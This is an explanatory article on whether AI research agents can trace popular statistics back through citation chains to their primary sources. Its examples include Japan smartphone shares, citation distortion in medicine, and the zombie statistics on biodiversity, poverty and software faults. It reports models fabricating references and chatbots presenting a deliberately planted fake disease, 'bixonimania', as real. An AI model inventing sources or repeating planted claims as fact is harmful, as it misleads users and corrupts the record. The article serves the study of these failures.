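# Can AI Systems Trace Popular Statistics Back to Their Original Sources?

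## What does it mean to trace a statistic to its source?

Tracing a statistic means following it from the page where a reader found it back to the document in which somebody first produced it. That document is the primary source, and it contains the data or the method behind the number. A secondary source repeats a figure that somebody else produced. For example, a news article might report a survey's result, a company slide might quote the article, and an encyclopedia entry might quote the slide. A series like this, in which each document takes the claim from the one before, is called a citation chain. Each step from a document to the source it relies on is a hop, so the encyclopedia entry is three hops from the survey.

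Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what people did to it along the way. Popular statistics seldom come with that record, so a tracer has to rebuild it. The number often stays the same while its meaning changes. Drift is a gradual change in what people take a figure to measure as they repeat it. For example, a brand's share of phones sold in one quarter becomes its share of "the market", and then the share of people who own one of its phones. Distortion happens in a single step, when someone citing a source misstates what it contains. Both can happen without anyone lying, and a tracer who clicks through the links without reading each page will miss them.

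Two kinds of AI system now do some of this work. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. A deep research agent searches and reads many pages over many steps, choosing what to look for next based on what it has found, and then writes a report with citations. Both give the reader a number with a citation, but the citation leads back only one step, to a page that may not be the number's original source.

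No known study tests whether an AI system can do the whole task, which is to trace a popular figure back through every intermediate source and then assess the original. Researchers have tested parts of it: whether systems with search reach the primary source, whether models detect that a figure has changed, and whether they can identify when many documents rely on a single one. Any answer about the whole task has to combine these partial results.

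### One number, followed back

One example is the sample report in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (February 2025), which announced the company's deep research agent. The prompt asked for "adoption rates" of iOS (the iPhone's operating system) and Android (Google's) over the past ten years in twenty countries, along with advice on where to market a translation app for iPhones. The report's table lists Japan at about 69% iOS and 31% Android. A single note below it credits the phone shares for all twenty countries to "StatCounter/Statista data (2023–24)". The report later uses the Japanese figure to support a recommendation, naming Japan among its top choices and giving the country's "iPhone dominance" as a reason.

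That same month the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, checked the Japanese number against both of the credited sources.

Statcounter measures web traffic by counting views of pages that carry its tag and sorting them by the kind of phone used. Evans found that it did not give 69% for Japan, or at least had not done so for more than a year. He also thought it was the wrong source, because iPhone owners tend to use their phones more, so a count of traffic overstates their number. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, reproduces Statcounter's figures for December 2022, which were 67.11% iOS and 32.76% Android. The iOS share is close enough to 69% to suggest that the agent's figure comes from some month of the Statcounter series, but there is no way to confirm this because a single note covers twenty countries.

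Statista collects other people's data and asks visitors to register or pay to see it. After some effort, Evans found that its figure came from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which had 63% Android and 36% iOS, nearly the reverse of the table. It is less clear whether Kantar counted phones in use or phones sold. Its numbers move by as much as 20 percentage points from one month to the next, which would be unusual for phones in use but possible for sales. Chan (2022), in *iOS sees market growth thanks to iPhone 13 series popularity*, describes a Kantar study of smartphone sales that includes Japan, and credits that year's growth in iOS share to a single new model. If Statista drew on that study, the 36% is a share of phones bought, which can differ greatly from the share of phones in use. But this is a guess, since Evans does not identify the series.

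He then looked for the number he would have wanted, the split among phones in use, and found about 53% Android and 47% iOS in what he described as a Japanese regulator's survey. His figures and page number match a February 2023 report by the Japan Fair Trade Commission, which has 53.4% and 46.6%. But a footnote in the report credits the data to a 2022 white paper from the Mobile Society Research Institute of NTT Docomo, a Japanese mobile operator. The commission did run its own consumer survey, but according to the Japan Fair Trade Commission's *モバイルOS等実態調査報告書（概要）* (2023), a slide summary of the report, it recruited 1,000 iPhone users and 1,000 Android users. Because that split was fixed in advance, the survey could not measure market share. So an experienced analyst checking a machine's sourcing found a much better number but did not trace it to its original source.

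Other writers also failed to credit Docomo. Wolters Kluwer's *Japan FTC Published Report on Mobile OS and App Distribution Sector Inquiry*, a summary for lawyers, attributes the two percentages to the commission's report and does not mention Docomo. PocketGamer.biz's *Japan Fair Trade Commission reveals Apple and Android revenue and distribution* gives the 53.4% shortly after describing the commission's survey of 2,000 consumers, so a reader would naturally assume the figure came from that survey.

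This example concerns an early version of the agent. At launch, OpenAI warned that it could make up facts, might have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain its answers were. The company added a visual browser in July 2025 and an option to restrict searches to trusted sites in February 2026. The Japanese figure was still on the announcement page after the February update. A single number, chosen by one critic because he knew the subject, cannot establish an error rate for the 2025 product, let alone for current systems. The example is useful here because readers can inspect the documents, which contain different kinds of mistakes.

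### Three questions that are easy to run together

Evans wrote that the Japanese figure prompted two questions: "is that what those sources say, and are they right?" He rightly treated them as very different. The Docomo footnote suggests a third question, whether the number originated in those sources.

Whether the cited page contains the number is the narrowest of these questions and the easiest to answer, since someone only has to open the page and look. For Japan, neither cited page contained the number given. Statcounter had not shown 69% for over a year, and Statista's figure indicated the opposite. If the agent had copied the 36% from Statista correctly, the citation would have passed this check, but the reader would still not have known who collected the data or what they measured.

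Determining whether the page is the origin takes more work. Statcounter produces its own data, so it is a primary source for page views. Statista is not a primary source, and neither is the competition regulator for this figure, even though its report looks official. A tracer needs positive evidence of an origin, such as a described method, a sample or a collection date. The lack of a further citation proves little, because writers often omit credits. The Wolters Kluwer summary has no reference to Docomo, for example, so a reader could easily conclude that the regulator had collected the data itself.

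The remaining question is whether the origin is right about what the prompt asked. The prompt asked about "adoption", while the table's columns are headed "market share", and neither term specifies what to count. Evans lists several possibilities: unit sales, phones in use, share of use and spending on apps. A number's binding is the entity, concept, period, unit and scope it refers to. The Docomo figure, for instance, counts people in 2022 by the one phone they used most, and excludes everyone who named something other than an iPhone or an Android phone. When the Japan Fair Trade Commission includes people who named a tablet, a smartphone made for older users or a smartphone with another operating system, but still excludes those with conventional feature phones, Android falls to 51.2% and the iPhone to 44.6%.

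The choice of binding matters far more than that adjustment. The commission's report also gives app-store sales for 2021 from the data firm Sensor Tower, which were about ¥1.59 trillion for Apple's store and ¥1.04 trillion for Google's. Including these sales figures, there are now four answers to what looked like one question.

| What somebody counted in Japan | iOS | Android | Who produced the data |
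|---|---|---|---|
| Web page views, December 2022 | 67.11% | 32.76% | Statcounter |
| App-store sales, 2021 | about 60% | about 40% | Sensor Tower |
| People, by the phone they use most, 2022 | 46.6% | 53.4% | NTT Docomo's research institute |
| Not stated, possibly phones sold | 36% | 63% | Kantar |

Each of these could be an accurate count of something. Evans is surely right that page views are a poor guide to how many people own an iPhone. Yet the person in the sample prompt wanted to sell an iPhone app, and for that purpose spending on apps may be a better guide than ownership, in which case Japan looks attractive after all. The agent's advice may have been sound even though its number was unsupported. To judge whether the origin is right, a tracer has to know what the figure is for, and can't learn that just by following links.

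The answers are also largely independent. The Wolters Kluwer page contains the 46.6% figure, which is a reasonable estimate, but the page is not its origin. Statcounter is an origin, but a misleading one for ownership. Doing well at matching numbers to cited pages is therefore little evidence of the other two abilities.

### How a trace can end

The best outcome of a trace is a primary source that supports the claim as people repeat it. A trace may also end at a source that gives a different number, or the same number for something else. The Statista branch of the Japanese trace ended this way, with the shares nearly swapped.

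Some traces lead in a circle. A report cites a news article, the article cites an encyclopedia entry, and the entry cites the report. Each citation may be accurate, but none leads to a measurement. Other traces stop at the oldest document anyone can find, which either gives the figure with no method or source or credits a study that nobody can locate.

A loop or a dead end is a correct answer when the citations really do lead there. Some figures have no source that anyone can produce, as people who traced certain famous statistics by hand discovered. An AI system that lays out the loop has finished the job. If it instead keeps searching until it finds a respectable document with a similar number, and presents that as the origin, it adds a false link to the chain and makes the figure look better supported than before. Both users and tests encourage this error, because users who ask for a source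 want to be given one, and a test whose answer key lists only documents gives no marks for answering that there isn't one.

A loop is easier to prove than a verdict of "no source". The tracer can list the documents in order, and anyone can check each citation, along with any other credits in those documents that might lead out of the loop. "No source" is harder to prove because the missing study may be behind a paywall, in an out-of-print book, on a page that has since changed, or in another language. The credit to Docomo, for example, is in a Japanese footnote, so a search limited to English summaries could have ended at the commission. A useful report of a dead end therefore includes where the tracer looked and why the search stopped, and it distinguishes "could not open the document" from "found no sign that the document exists".

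The answer "no source" also needs evidence in each case. A system that gave it whenever the search became difficult would be right about every baseless statistic and wrong about every sound one with an obscure origin, so a test would need both kinds to show whether the system can tell them apart. Even a well-supported "no source" does not make the number false, because someone may have counted properly and left no record. But until that count is found, many pages repeating the figure give no more reason to believe it than one page does.

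## How does a weak figure become widely cited?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from science, because scientists list their sources and databases index those lists. Journalists and marketers leave far fewer records of their sources. The known error rates therefore describe scientific papers, mostly in medicine and computing, and the rates for other kinds of writing could be higher or lower.

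### A claim that outgrew its data

The neurologist Steven Greenberg produced the most detailed map of how a weak claim gained acceptance. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) studied the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid and the protein injures them. β amyloid also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented the belief as likely or established.

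Greenberg searched PubMed, the US index of medical literature, for every English-language paper up to October 2007 that discussed the claim, and found 242. He noted which contained data on the claim and which only repeated it. He then classified the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical, and combined the papers and citations into a network. From the network he identified three ways the claim had gained authority: citation bias, amplification and invention.

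Citation bias means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Greenberg compared ten papers that reported primary data on a claim about β amyloid. Four supported the claim, but they all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in the rest, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, and the six critical ones received 6%. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the neglected ones, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the gap. It never cited one of those two again, though it cited other primary data on β amyloid 104 times.

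Greenberg uses the term "amplification" for authors supporting a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. Here those were mostly review articles, which summarise other people's research. He measured the effect by counting paths, which are routes from one paper to another through successive citations. About 63% of all paths ran through a single review, and 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The growth in paths is less alarming than it sounds, because each new citation of a review adds a path to every paper the review cites. If a review cites four papers and fifty papers cite the review, that alone makes two hundred paths. But neither increase came from new measurements, and by the end the critical view had only 21 citations and 28 paths.

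In citation laundering, a weak claim appears in a more respected document, and later authors cite that document. This works because readers who check the citation and find a review in a good journal usually stop there, so they don't see how weak the original was. Lawyers similarly credited the Japanese phone figure to the competition regulator, although the survey behind that figure was reasonable.

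Invention covers several ways of creating a fact through citation alone. One part of the amyloid claim was that the protein builds up before any other damage appears. Greenberg found this idea in 27 papers, backed by 37 citations. Nine of the citations led to papers that said nothing about timing. Others led to papers that had proposed the idea only as a hypothesis, which later papers cited as fact. Invention also includes citing a source for something close to the opposite of its findings. Three papers cited one study as confirming the amyloid claim, although it had found none of the relevant proteins in three of its five patients. Within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 citation paths.

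Greenberg simulated the network to see how much the bias mattered. In his simulation, every author who made a supportive claim also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time, and five of the six neglected papers ranked among the network's authorities. He suspected that many of the real authors had never heard of the critical data, since no review article mentioned them. Money may also have played a part, as Greenberg found citation bias or invention in eight of the nine successful grant applications he obtained that discussed the claim.

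His method shows how people came to believe the claim, but it can't show whether the claim is false, and he ran no experiments to test it. He also studied only one belief, so the network can't show how common such cases are.

### A five-sentence letter

A claim can also go wrong when everyone cites the original. In 1980 Porter and Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about roughly 40,000 hospital patients, around a third of whom had received opioids. They reported that addiction was rare among those with no history of it.

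In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues at the University of Toronto published an analysis of everyone who had cited the letter. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing author had portrayed it. They counted 608 citations, of which 439 (72%) used the letter to support the safety of opioids, according to Inverse. Nearly 500 articles did not mention that the patients were in hospital, according to The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*.

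Omitting the hospital setting did the most to mislead readers. In a hospital, staff hand out the drugs and watch the patient. Doctors in the 1990s wanted to know about people with chronic pain taking pills at home, and Porter and Jick had no data on them. A citing paper could therefore repeat the finding word for word and still change its scope completely. This didn't require a chain of intermediaries, and anyone who opened the letter could have read it in under a minute.

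The effect of the citations is harder to establish. Leung and colleagues believed that "this citation pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis" by easing doctors' worries about addiction, but their study counted citations, not prescriptions. Citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995, which suggests that some authors were looking for support for a conclusion they already held.

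The news coverage added its own distortions. The researchers had said they believed misuse of the letter contributed, but WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* stated that it "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing. Inverse summarised the letter as a claim about patients with chronic pain, the same misreading that Leung and colleagues had documented.

### How often authors misstate their sources

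The letter is an extreme case, but smaller errors of this kind are routine. Dozens of research teams have looked up the works cited in published medical papers and judged whether each one supports the sentence that cites it. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even when the sentence isn't a direct quotation.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 of these studies and estimated an error rate of 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. An update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations and estimated an error rate of 16.9%, with major errors at 8.0%.

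The difference comes from a change in counting, not from progress. Many of the original teams had divided the number of errors by the number of references they checked, but authors cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. If a team checks 100 references that authors used 156 times and finds 25 misstatements, the rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per use. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate per use for their original 28 studies, they got 17.0%. They found no sign of improvement since research on the problem began in the 1980s.

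Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made the same correction and got a misquotation rate of 14.5%. He pointed out that earlier researchers had often reported the ratio of errors to references as a percentage, so they had used the wrong denominator for one of the main figures in research on misquotation.

The newer estimate also has a weakness. For 22 of the 46 studies, Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of uses from the 1.56 average. Those studies had an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the others. The results also vary so much that another study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. "About one in six" is a fair summary for medicine, but a more precise figure would be unreliable.

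Major errors usually mean that the source doesn't support the claim at all. Minor errors can still matter to someone tracing a number. In an example from one of the earliest studies, an author kept the number but changed the unit, writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

These rates are per citation, and a popular figure may pass through several. If 8% of citations contain a major error and the errors are independent, a chain of five citations has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one major error. Independence is doubtful, because people probably repeat a striking misstatement more often than a dull correct statement. Baethge and Jergas also found that 5.3% of quotations pointed to a secondary source, so the reader has to follow at least one more citation even when everything is accurate.

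### Copying without reading

Authors may misstate a source because they never opened it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to estimate how often that happens by studying misprints in the volume number, page or year in citations of a famous paper, which had been cited 4,300 times. Around ten thousand such misprints are possible, so two authors will hardly ever make the same one by chance, and a misprint that recurs has probably been copied.

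Simkin and Roychowdhury found 196 misprints in citations of one paper, of which only 45 were distinct, so the other 151 must be copies. If everyone who made a new misprint had the original in front of them, and everyone who repeated one did not, the share of readers would be 45 out of 196, or 23%. That is an upper limit, because some people surely made new misprints while copying from a reference list. They settled on about 20%, which would mean that four in five citers had not read the paper.

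The misprints are good evidence that people copy references. They show that people haven't read the paper only if everyone who reads a paper also takes its details from the paper itself. But an author can read a paper carefully and still paste the reference from a colleague's list, and the same misprint would appear if the author had read nothing. The estimate also depends on people who left a misprint being typical of everyone who cites the paper. It can only be made for famous papers, because only they collect enough misprints to analyse, and people may well treat obscure sources differently.

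Earlier attempts to measure copying got different results. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up by Simkin and Roychowdhury, discusses two of them. One pair of researchers found that six out of seven authors had copied a citation, which fits the estimate but is a tiny sample. Broadus looked at 148 papers and put the rate of copying at 23%. Simkin and Roychowdhury objected that he assumed all the copying came from one well-known book, so he would have missed people who copied from elsewhere.

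Reference software has since made misprints a less reliable sign that researchers haven't read what they cite, because someone who has read a paper in full can still import a faulty reference to it. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, and 72.6% of those who answered the question said they mostly get references from the "Cite" button in Google Scholar. They also found sixteen conference papers that cited a real paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title. The error probably came from the cite button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, which returned the wrong title when they tried it.

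*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), which presents a program for checking citations, has already distorted this small finding. It states that GhostCite documented "the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers". The cited paper, AugMix, exists and is easy to find, but its title is wrong in those sixteen reference lists.

### References that models make up

Before language models, a bad citation usually led to a real document that didn't support the claim. Now the document may not exist, because a model writing references from memory produces text that resembles a reference without looking anything up. It often combines the names of real researchers and a real journal with an invented title.

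Xu and colleagues tested how often AI models give references that cannot be found. They asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. They got about 332,000 usable references and searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. The share they could not match ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek's model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 50.92%. The share was highest for recent work. It was 98.75% for references dated 2025, compared with 27.61% for those dated 2000, which makes sense for models whose training stopped before most of the 2025 papers came out. Asking for a fixed number of references also encourages padding, because a model that can correctly name only six papers must still list ten.

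Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, used a test closer to how people write. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to fill the gap without web search. Overall, 55.4% of the answers named a paper that doesn't exist. The share was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026, so newer models do better but are still unreliable. Even the best model gave an entirely correct reference only 54.6% of the time. When models did find a real paper, they often got the first author right and made up the rest.

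Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. For tracing a statistic, having fewer invented references is worth the extra refusals, because a refusal wastes little of a researcher's time and a false reference may waste hours. Only one other model declined more than 3% of the time.

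The test's difficulty probably raised the rates. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a published fabrication. Those gaps may never have had a right answer, though any real paper would have counted as verifiable. The models almost never reproduced the original fake reference and generally made up a new one, so at least in this test, they weren't spreading old fabrications from memory. If the same fake reference appears in many papers, the more likely cause is people copying from each other.

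None of this is much evidence about models that search. Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect from switching search on, but they reached the models through a third-party service, and they warn that its search setting may not have activated the companies' own tools. In an informal test reported in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce a completely invented reference and failed every time, although it did get authors and identifiers wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the 50.92% for GPT-5. The chatbot may have been searching the web while the model behind the third-party service wasn't, but Bienz and colleagues don't say whether search was on. Different prompts might also explain the difference.

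### How many reach print

Several teams have looked for such references in published work. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations through a program that flagged 2,530 as suspicious, and sixteen assistants spent a month checking those by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, including 136 that cited real papers but got details wrong. Bienz and colleagues checked the proceedings of four supercomputing conferences from before and after chatbots arrived.

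Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, worked with a company that sells citation-checking software. The company screened about 4,000 publications from five large publishers, and *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, where they tried to match 111 million references to known titles. Because some references had always failed to match for innocent reasons such as poor indexing, they took the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess.

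| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | Invalid references in 0.89% of papers on average up to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025 |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four supercomputing conferences, 2021 and 2025 | None in 2021; 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from 2025 | At least one in 65 publications |
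| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers from four repositories, 2020–2025 | An estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 |

The rows use different units, so they can't be compared directly. Naddaf and Quill scaled their 65 up to more than 110,000 publications across all 2025 literature, which they call a rough estimate. Zhao and colleagues counted individual references in only four repositories. Their data ended in August 2025, so the annual total assumes the trend continued through December.

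All four teams found the problem in 2025, and the three that also looked at earlier years found a rise. Language models are the obvious explanation, and Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. But nobody can prove where a given reference came from. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in papers from 2020, when no chatbot could have supplied them. They suggest that some were mistakes and others pointed to documents the public can't see.

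References to papers that don't exist are still a small share of all references. By August 2025, they made up an estimated 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the repositories and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Quotation errors, where a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for, are far more common.

Invented references still get through the checks. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the untraceable references were still there. Google Scholar creates an entry for anything that authors cite, so some phantom papers now have their own entries, which makes them harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so a fake that enough people had copied would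 have passed their test. This is one reason to think that their total is too low.

To somebody tracing a statistic, a phantom reference looks like a lost source. It has an author, a year and perhaps a page number, but the document is missing. Bienz and colleagues found that one otherwise untraceable conference citation matched a title on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. The upload was an unfinished text with empty figures, and its date was the submission deadline for the paper that cited it. The researchers don't claim to know what happened, but somebody may have produced the source to fit the citation.

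### A planted claim that came back as a citation

A model with search can repeat a false claim without inventing anything if someone else has put the claim online. The best-documented case is bixonimania, a made-up disease that came to public attention in 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented the condition, which supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids from looking at screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it.

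The team left plenty of warnings. The lead author's invented name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some of these answers were to questions about eyelid colour that didn't mention the disease.

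Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data gets into a model, but the speed of the result suggests that search played a larger role. Futurism reports that the first chatbot answers appeared within weeks of the uploads, which is little time for companies to collect new pages, train a model on them and release it. A chatbot that searched for the term would have found the preprints immediately and very little else.

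Three researchers at an institute in India then cited the preprints in an article for *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. The journal retracted the article after the hoax came to light. Until then, anyone who looked up bixonimania could have cited a peer-reviewed paper instead of a joke preprint, an example of citation laundering through a single intermediate paper.

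The role of chatbots in this last step is less certain than many retellings suggest. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an essay on AI in scientific discovery, states that human researchers spread claims about the disease because they relied on AI output, citing *Nature*'s report. Smithsonian magazine's account supports a weaker conclusion, that the scientists who cited the preprints can't have read them. They might have got the references from a chatbot, or found them with an ordinary search and copied the titles.

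Early in 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac noticed that an article in a dental journal had cited him for a *Nature* paper he never wrote. The paper's title resembled that of one of his preprints. One of the article's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the corrupted reference, which got into the article during drafting even though the team had checked its references. The journal corrected the reference in March.

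Neither case involved a statistic, but a false number would probably spread more easily than a false disease. A doctor might wonder why no textbook mentions bixonimania, while readers would have much less reason to suspect a made-up percentage in a serious-looking market report.

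## What happened when people traced famous statistics?

A zombie statistic is a figure that people keep repeating even though it has no sound basis or has been refuted. A few researchers and journalists have traced such figures by hand and documented their steps, with very different results.

### 80% of the world's biodiversity

For about twenty years, UN agencies, conservation groups and journalists have repeated the claim that 80% of the world's biodiversity lies in the territories of Indigenous Peoples. Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024) looked for the number's source in *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples it is meant to support*. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science, an index of journal articles, for the claim and its variants, including "eighty" and "biological diversity". They found 348 documents that contained it, none from before 2002.

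The oldest, a paper for the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, gave no source for the figure. Its title describes it as a dialogue paper by Indigenous people, so the number may have come from participants in the talks rather than UN staff. Four more reports repeated the figure without a source over the next six years. A 2008 World Bank report did cite a source, and it seems to have done the most to bring the figure into academic journals.

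The World Bank's citation led to a 2005 publication by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Its closest match for the statistic was a remark that seven Indigenous communities in the Philippines were maintaining more than 80% of the original forest cover in their area.

Another branch went back further, through a 2009 report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to a chapter in the 2001 *Encyclopedia of Biodiversity*. The chapter contains the sentence "nearly 80% of the terrestrial ecoregions are inhabited by one or more indigenous peoples". An ecoregion is a large area with its own typical mix of species, and the figure is the share of the world's 136 land ecoregions that had any Indigenous inhabitants. A region with one small community counted as much as a region that was entirely Indigenous land, so the figure can't show what share of species lives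 on Indigenous land.

Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues describe the chapter only as the earliest "potential" source. Its number and subject match those in the 2002 paper, but that paper has no citation, so nobody can show that its writers had seen the encyclopedia.

They also concluded that the claim is wrong, because nobody could have calculated it. Biodiversity includes variety within species and among ecosystems, which have no common unit. Counting species doesn't work either, since scientists haven't described millions of them. The same argument applies to any single percentage, including a low one. The team stressed that Indigenous lands matter a great deal for conservation. In *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity*, Shankland (2024) had no objection to the research but found *Nature*'s headline that there was "no basis" for the claim very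 unhelpful.

By August 2024 the figure had appeared in 186 peer-reviewed articles and in a news story in *Nature* itself. One journal article had raised it to 85%, and a fact-checking service had confirmed it. The team found only two documents that questioned it, one of them in a footnote.

### 70% of the world's poor

In January 2014 Carly Fiorina, a former head of Hewlett-Packard, told an American television audience that 70% of people in abject poverty are women. Jon Greenberg (2014), a journalist at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traced the number to the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report* of May 1995. It appears there twice in passing, in the foreword and the overview. The report has more than 200 pages, but none of its tables breaks down the extremely poor by sex.

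Even the wording of the claim that women are 70% of the world's poor is inconsistent. In Oxfam's *Are women really 70% of the world's poor?*, Duncan Green noticed that the main text uses "female", which includes girls, while the summary uses "women".

The documents led no further, so Jon Greenberg asked people who had been there. Inge Kaul, who ran the office behind the report in 1995, wouldn't say whether she had written the lines. She thought the figure had most likely come from the report's data on the gap between men's and women's earnings. UN statisticians disagreed, with good reason, since an earnings gap doesn't show how many poor people are women. Robert Johnston, a former chief of statistical services at the UN, searched for about a month with other former UN staff and concluded that the figure was "inexplicable except as a mistake". He suspected that it came from partial studies,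 some of which had counted women and children together. The economist who wrote Economics and Poverty's *Gender and poverty* had asked the report's statistician about the figure soon after the report came out, and hadn't got a source either.

In 1997 Alain Marcoux, a demographer at the Food and Agriculture Organization, tested the number instead of tracing it. If women and girls made up 70% of 1.3 billion poor people, they would outnumber poor men and boys by 520 million (910 million to 390 million). Boys and girls are about equally common in poor families, so nearly all of that surplus would have to be adults. Marcoux calculated that there would be almost five poor women for every poor man, an imbalance he thought nobody had ever observed on a significant scale.

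World Bank economists later put men at 50.1% of the very poorest, based on about 600 surveys in 73 countries. The World Bank acknowledges that such surveys generally measure poverty by household and treat all members as equally poor, so they miss a woman who goes without in a family just above the poverty line. UN Women (2017) and the World Bank analysed surveys from 89 countries and found more women than men in poverty, with differences by age and marital status. Still, the World Bank puts women's share of the extremely poor at about 50%.

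Other people kept using the 70% figure after UN statisticians stopped. The aid organisation CARE told its 10,000 employees to drop it in 2008, but in 2014 the figure was on the website of CARE's international office. New employees kept finding it in old reports, where it looked valid, and headquarters kept sending out the same warning.

### Software faults that cost 100 times more

Programmers often hear that a fault costs 100 times more to fix if they find it late, a figure credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who investigates poorly supported claims about software, traced it to a textbook by Pressman, whose source was 1981 course notes for a class called "Implementing Software Inspections". Bossavit's notes, *Rubric*, quote the original ratios, in which an error that costs 1 unit to fix during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60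 to 100 after release.

Bossavit then tried to find out what the institute was. He found no trace of it on IBM's website. On Google Scholar he found the names of a few people who had worked there, and he searched for them using their middle names, which citations usually leave out. One of them, Claude Burrill, had described the institute as an educational unit of IBM that offered advanced courses. Old advertisements showed that it was running by 1967 and had changed its name before 1982. Some biographies confuse it with the IBM Systems Research Institute, a different body in New York.

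Bossavit found that the "IBM study" people cite was a training programme, and that any data behind the ratios date from 1981 or earlier. He never found the course notes. A reader who had also looked for them without success commented under Bossavit's own notes that recent studies don't show the effect.

Hillel Wayne wrote in the newsletter Computer Things that the IBM study "doesn't exist", which goes a little too far. Pressman described the ratios as based on costs from large software projects, and the instructor may have had real figures. Nobody can now check what the figures covered, so they can't support a general rule, but they weren't necessarily made up.

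Both the claim and its citation have changed along the way. Wayne found many articles stating that faults caught in requirements are 100 times cheaper to fix than faults caught in implementation, while Pressman's highest figure compared design with the period after release. *The Canonical Rework Studies*, a web page about the cost of software faults, recommends citing an internal IBM document called "Relative Costs of Fixing Defects", by the same institute, dated 1995. The institute had stopped using that name at least thirteen years earlier. The reference looks more solid than "course notes", and readers cannot look it up because the document is supposedly internal.

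### Ten bacteria for every human cell

For decades scientists wrote that bacteria in the human body outnumber human cells by ten to one. One biologist kept asking for the source at planning meetings for the Human Microbiome Project, a large study of the microbes in and on people. *Notes from 2007 for a blog post I should have written* (2014) describes the search, which went from Wikipedia to an online textbook to a paper that cited another paper. Each source had taken the number from somewhere else, and the biologist eventually got distracted and stopped.

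*How Many Cells Are in the Human Body* (Greshko, 2016) reports that the microbiologists Moselio Schaechter and Stanley Maloy got further in 2010. They found that many citations led to a 1977 review by Dwayne Savage, who had written only that the ratio "may" be true. Savage took his count of bacteria from T. D. Luckey and his count of human cells from a textbook that gave no support for that number.

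Luckey's 1972 calculation is one sentence long. He assumed 100 billion bacteria per gram of gut contents and about 1,000 grams of contents, which makes 100 trillion bacteria. Savage compared that with 10 trillion human cells. In *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body*, Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016) report that every paper they found that cited a source for the number of gut bacteria led back to Luckey's sentence.

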